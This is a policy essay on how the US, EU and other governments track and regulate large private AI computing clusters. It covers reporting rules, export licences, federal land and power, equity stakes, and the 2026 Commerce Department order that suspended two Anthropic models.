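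AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, though the entry rests on a copy from November 2024. There is no sign that the department later issued a final rule or formally withdrew the proposal. The department could hardly finalize it as written, because the text cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a president could order another survey without a new law as long as Congress keeps the Act's powers to collect information in force.

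*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the order showed that such reporting was administratively workable, even though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete. Calling it workable seems too generous, because BIS carried out one confidential survey of model developers and the quarterly reports on clusters never began. The government showed that it could send out a questionnaire within 90 days, but not that it could keep an accurate list of clusters.

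### Arguments about reporting

Pilz and colleagues argue that governments increasingly lack data on their own countries' AI infrastructure, which makes it harder to plan how to compete in AI. They suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. The American rule effectively required only the first. A company with 2.5 million H100s split into 50 separate clusters of 50,000 would not have had to report any of them, whichever number format was used to measure performance.

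Pilz and colleagues draw on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which makes the broader case for regulating AI through computing power. AI chips are physical objects that a government can detect and count, while data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Pilz and colleagues add that knowing other countries' computing capacity could help governments verify a future international agreement on AI.

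The Biden administration's own case was narrower, because it had to fit a law about defence production. BIS wanted the information to check that AI models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. It also said in its proposal that the government needed to know how many American companies had the hardware to build such models, so it could decide whether to support the industry.

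Companies have a reason to object to reporting, since the size of a cluster reveals something about their strategy. Pilz and colleagues note that companies often stay vague about the number and size of their largest systems to keep competitors from learning too much. Under the Defense Production Act, however, the government may not publish what companies report unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. This protects companies fairly well from their competitors, but it also means that a reporting rule would have done little for outside researchers, who would still have had to rely on satellite images and permits.

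Secrecy rules don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the information companies report. BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The locations of the largest sites would add little to what a spy could learn from Epoch AI's website. The companies' plans and their descriptions of how they protect their models would be much more valuable, and the proposal covered both. A rule that covered only clusters could leave out the security details and carry less risk.

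The paperwork is a weaker objection, at least for companies of this size. BIS estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is about two months' work for one person. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the burden would be trivial for companies that were spending billions of dollars on chips. It would matter more if the threshold stayed fixed until universities and small cloud companies began to cross it.

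A deeper objection is that computing power is a poor measure of what an AI system can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that thresholds like those in Biden's order become less effective as progress depends less on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A developer can also improve a model by training it further on particular tasks or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds another method, distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

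These developments weaken the case for the 10^26 threshold for models more than the case for the 10^20 threshold for clusters. Further training and longer answers also need chips, so a large cluster remains important whichever method its owner prefers. Still, a list of clusters can't replace tests of the models. A government can use it to see which companies are able to do a great deal of AI work and decide where to ask further questions.

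*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the American order nor the European Union's AI Act created an independent technical way to verify what companies report. But the Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, and the size of a large site is hard to hide from satellites. Outside estimates are approximate, so they could expose a company that reported only half its chips, but not one that underreported by a few percent to stay below the threshold.

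### What governments can learn in late 2026

Without the rule, the US government has mostly the same sources on large clusters as everyone else. SpaceX and Oracle disclosed figures for Colossus 2 and Abilene because investors wanted them, and the companies can stop publishing them when investors lose interest or competitors start paying attention. Air and building permits contain useful details about power and cooling, but they are scattered among state and local offices.

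Energy statistics are even less useful. The standard American figures generally count data centres as commercial users, along with shops and offices. The local power company knows how much electricity a site uses, but that figure doesn't show the type of chip, and 100 megawatts of Blackwell chips can do far more computing than 100 megawatts of H100s.

The European Union collects much more information about individual sites. Under energy-efficiency rules that took effect in 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their owner, operator, location, installed power, and electricity and water use every year. Fewer than 400 H100s would need that much power, so the threshold is about 250 times lower than the American one was at 16 bits. But operators do not have to report the number or type of their AI chips, and the public sees only combined figures for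 many sites. An official could use the reports to find a large data centre, but would have to ask the owner whether it trained AI models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they use more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model. Like the part of Biden's order that covers models, this requirement applies to the training run but not to other uses of the developer's clusters.

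Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed a bill closer to the European energy rules. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At Colossus's power use per chip, 50 megawatts would supply about 36,000 H100s, so the bill would cover smaller clusters than Biden's order did, though it concerns their environmental effects rather than their computing power.

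Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general rule in force that requires reporting a cluster's computing power. China's government may not need a public rule like this for clusters that state companies own, because it can ask those companies for the information.

The nearest American equivalent applies to exported chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. The same rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented this requirement as a way to stop customers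 from evading export controls by renting chips remotely. The Commerce Department should therefore receive a report if an American cloud company installs 50,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but the company does not have to tell the department if it installs them in Tennessee.

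## The powers governments have over the owners

A US official who learns that a company has installed 50,000 chips in Tennessee can do little about it unless the government has some other way to influence the company. Governments can buy from AI companies, take shares in them, restrict what they sell, and control the chips, land and electricity they need. The US government has used or considered each of these powers since 2025, with very different results.

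### Buying computers

The US Energy Department paid $325 million for Summit and Sierra. That was equal to a sixth of NVIDIA's $1.9 billion in data-centre sales in the year to January 2018, though part of the money went to IBM. NVIDIA's data-centre sales were $115 billion in the year to January 2025, and selling a machine at El Capitan's price would have increased them by about half a percent.

The computer scientists Daniel Reed, Dennis Gannon and Jack Dongarra warned about this loss of influence in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022), months before ChatGPT came out. They argued that smartphone and cloud companies now set the direction of the industry, that cloud companies were increasingly designing their own chips, and that scientists could no longer count on the market to produce the hardware they needed. They recommended that governments pay for large prototypes and design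 machines jointly with the companies that dominate the market.

Weapon and climate simulations need 64-bit arithmetic but AI training doesn't, so NVIDIA's treatment of it is a good test of the warning. The table gives NVIDIA's own ratings in trillions of operations per second, without the sparsity shortcut.

| Chip | Sales began | Best 64-bit speed | 16-bit speed | 64-bit as a share of 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
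| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 | 6% |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 6% |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 7% |
| B200 | 2024 | 37 | 2,250 | 1.6% |
| B300 | 2025 | about 1.25 | 2,250 | 0.06% |

For three generations the two speeds rose together. Then NVIDIA nearly halved the 64-bit speed in the B200 and almost eliminated it in the B300, using the space on the chip for very short number formats. About 42,000 H100s would match El Capitan's 64-bit peak, but it would take 2.2 million B300s, almost four times as many chips as Colossus 2 has.

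The B300 is a version for AI, however, and NVIDIA still serves scientific customers. Its next chip, Rubin, is rated at 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about as fast as the H100 on general arithmetic. For matrix multiplication, NVIDIA offers software that splits each 64-bit number into several shorter ones, multiplies the pieces on the AI circuits and adds up the results. This helps less with simulations that spend most of their time on other operations or waiting for memory. The Energy Department has ordered Rubin chips for laboratories in Berkeley and Los Alamos, but it is adapting its programs to a chip that NVIDIA designed mainly for AI companies.

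AMD has gone further to suit the laboratories and is making a separate chip, the MI430X, that keeps strong 64-bit hardware. The first machines announced to use it include Oak Ridge's Discovery and a European supercomputer in France. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than NVIDIA, so a national laboratory matters more to it, both as a customer and as an advertisement. Public buyers can still shape chip design if they are willing to work with a supplier that needs them, but they have much less influence on NVIDIA, whose chips fill most of the largest company sites.

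Governments also buy access to finished AI models and can stop buying. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier and tried to label it a "supply chain risk", a step that Rozenshtein (2026) calls legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Losing such a large customer did not stop Anthropic, which had many others, from releasing a new model to the public by June, when it was still fighting the decision in court.

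### Licensing chips and supplying land and power

The US government has far more influence over the planned campuses in the Gulf, because American export law covers the chips. In May 2025 it reached an outline agreement with the United Arab Emirates. According to press reports, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, the Abu Dhabi company building Stargate UAE, and most of the rest to American companies operating there. The chips still needed export licences, and the Commerce Department took months to grant the first ones. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements.

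For G42, that was about a third of one year's reported allowance. Licensing chips in batches gives the United States repeated opportunities to set conditions, and a half-empty campus is expensive for its owner. A Gulf government that owns the land, the power plant and part of the company can still need US permission to fill the building with chips.

The power is weaker once the chips have left the country. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that enforcement depends on tracking goods by serial number. AI chips are much better suited to such controls than software is, but they can still go missing. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been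 unaware of it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

#### Federal land

Companies do not need a licence to buy chips inside the United States, but the government can offer them land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to find sites to lease to companies for large AI data centres. The companies would have had to pay the full cost, meet security standards, use some American-made chips and assess the national-security implications of models they developed there. The required assessments would have given the government some say over the models as well as the data centres.

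President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one aimed at faster permits. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. As a landlord, the department can still write conditions into a lease. Argonne's request for partners, for example, offers the laboratory's land as part of a deal that would give researchers time on the machine.

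No company has to accept such a bargain, and the five largest company sites of November 2026 all stand on private land. But a federal site can offer a faster start. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated the cost of delay for a 100 MW data centre. If that cost grows in proportion to size, starting a 1-gigawatt campus a year earlier on a federal site would be worth more than $5 billion to the company. The government could ask for a good deal of computing time or information in return and still leave the company better off than it would be elsewhere. Typical state tax breaks are worth only about 60 percent as much as avoiding the delay.

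#### Electricity and permits

Companies can avoid federal land more easily than they can avoid the local power supplier. Colossus 2 depends on the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority for its planned new power connection. The president appoints the authority's board, so the federal government has indirect influence over how fast the world's largest AI site can grow. In most of the country, however, private utilities supply the power and state commissions regulate them.

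In theory, permits give local officials similar influence. But the county decided on the gas turbines at the first Colossus only after they were in place, and officials who decide that late must either approve what is already there or shut down a machine worth billions. Power suppliers and permit offices deal with the grid and air quality, and they rarely have legal grounds to ask what a company is training.

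### Taking shares

In June 2026 the US government considered becoming a part owner of the AI companies. The news outlet NOTUS reported the idea on 4 June, and Trump confirmed it the next day (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Trump described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". White House officials had reportedly been discussing it for more than a year with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which could pay dividends to American households.

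The proposals differed greatly in size. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics. In early July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered 5 percent and that the talks were at an early stage. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give the same amount, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

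There is no sign that OpenAI had transferred any shares by early December. *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) had predicted that the plan would probably come to nothing, and objected that the administration would own part of a company it was regulating. The conflict of interest is real, because if citizens received dividends from OpenAI, the government would cost them money by delaying an OpenAI model.

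Even a completed deal might have given the government little control. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special rights to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. Control depends much more on the rights attached to the shares than on the percentage owned. The reports on OpenAI concern dividends and mention no such vetoes.

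A stake in OpenAI would also not have made the government a part owner of the Abilene supercomputer, because Oracle owns the chips there. The 50 percent stake Sanders proposed could have had a larger effect if it came with voting rights and covered companies that own their own clusters, such as SpaceX. SpaceX's sites might then have counted as mixed or public.

### Restricting models

The US government's most forceful action of 2026 restricted two AI models rather than chips. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

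#### What led to the order

Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, but the researcher found the workaround by testing the model, which requires no access to the hardware.

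The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

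#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule usually requires. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

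The law probably does not stretch that far. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone using a hosted model only exchanges text with it and never sees the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had written in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology.

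The government could reply that foreigners might copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay responds that the rule on releases inside the country exempts compiled software, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The department had also cited a provision about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, yet its letter covered every foreign national. One company sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

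In January the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. If enacted, it would settle whether the controls apply. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

#### What the government gained

On 26 June the department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a letter quoted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments.

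In 18 days the government had obtained continuing commitments, including reports, that no AI law required. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and were not legally required to.

The pressure seems to have extended to Anthropic's main competitor. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, on the day the government partly relaxed its ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had agreed to a request, and the government published no order. Altman wrote that the company considered the process not quite optimal. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, though it might have agreed anyway.

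#### Voluntary agreements

The administration's official policy was cooperation. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models, for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI.

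A second order and an agreement with the industry followed on 29 September, when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On 3 December the government and the companies set the first deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

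Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the agreement is not binding. After June, however, a company that ignored it would have to consider whether another letter might follow. The signatories include the owners of some of the largest clusters and the main supplier of their chips, but the published deadlines concern the safety and control of models and do not require anyone to report the size of a cluster.

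#### The three bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace this mixture of requests and threats with a legal process. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
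| Who tests the models | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition | no binding federal safety standards | government approval before release | government safety standards |
| Form | bill | bill | discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also come closest to regulating the supercomputers themselves. Under the Act, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is computing power. To enforce a limit on computing power, CAISI would need to know how many chips a developer was using, including those it rented from Oracle or Amazon. The abandoned reporting rule would have supplied some of that information.

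Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. By then, the largest site would be about six times as powerful if its power kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently. However, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had voted on none of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The first version of the FRONTIER Act had support from both parties. It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden some new state laws, according to an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and its original Republican co-sponsor has not formally joined it. Unpassed bills lapse when the current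 Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A company that has lost its main product for 18 days has good reason to prefer a law that allows appeals, even if the law is strict.

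### Whether private ownership has weakened governments

The owners' wealth and their choice of location may weaken governments' power over them. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, roughly 2 percent of the country's economic output. No government has a comparable budget for AI hardware. Companies can also choose where to build, so a government that demands too much may end up with no data centre to regulate. In the same analysis, a one-year delay would drop the United States from the top group to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

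The opposite argument is that a few companies with enormous fixed sites are easier to regulate than thousands of small companies would be. A campus that uses a gigawatt of electricity can't be hidden or quickly moved. It needs permits, a power connection and hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of those chips come from a handful of designers that depend largely on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC.

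How much a government can demand of a company depends largely on the stage of the project. Before construction, the company can take its money elsewhere, so the government can demand no more than the speed and power supply it offers are worth to the company. Afterwards, leaving is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that about $10 billion of the $31 billion spent at Abilene, Texas, went on land, construction and utilities, which cannot be moved. Oracle could in theory move the servers, but only to another site with hundreds of megawatts to spare, and the industry is short of such sites. It would also need an American licence to send them to the Gulf.

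The company that uses the chips can move much more easily than the company that owns them. Anthropic runs its models on chips in Indiana and Tennessee, and could shift some work between the two states without moving any hardware. Indiana could pressure Amazon, which owns the chips there, but would struggle to control what Anthropic trains. The federal government has power over both companies wherever the work runs, and in June it dealt directly with Anthropic.

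The federal government can also stop a company more easily than it can direct one. The Energy Department can choose the projects for a machine it owns and give one team the whole computer for a week. The letter to Anthropic took two models offline, but it could not have made the company use the idle chips for medical research. The Defense Production Act does let the president require companies to put national-defence contracts ahead of other work. However, no president is known to have used it to obtain time on an AI cluster, and it would not cover most civilian science.

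The government's own interests also limit its use of these powers. Rozenshtein observes that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. This restraint is likely to grow as more jobs and investment depend on these companies. Private ownership may therefore weaken the US government less by reducing its legal powers than by giving it more reason not to use them. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the government has lost much of its influence over how AI computers are designed and what they work on, but can still stop a leading company within a day.

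#### Governments that host few machines

Few other governments are in this position. The United States hosted almost three-quarters of the computing performance in Epoch AI's dataset in May 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI sites in operation. A government with no such sites in its country can't withhold permits from their owners and can learn little about them from its own power companies.

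Some of these countries can influence the owners through exports or access to their markets. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The South Korean and Dutch governments can restrict those exports, though doing so would hurt their own companies and could provoke the United States. The European Union has a large market, and under its AI Act the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from sale in Europe, wherever they trained it.

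A government can use these powers to keep a model out of its country, but not to keep it available there. When the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, users worldwide lost it on the same evening, and their governments had no say in when it came back. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. The planned gigafactories would only partly help, because they would probably still run on American chips.
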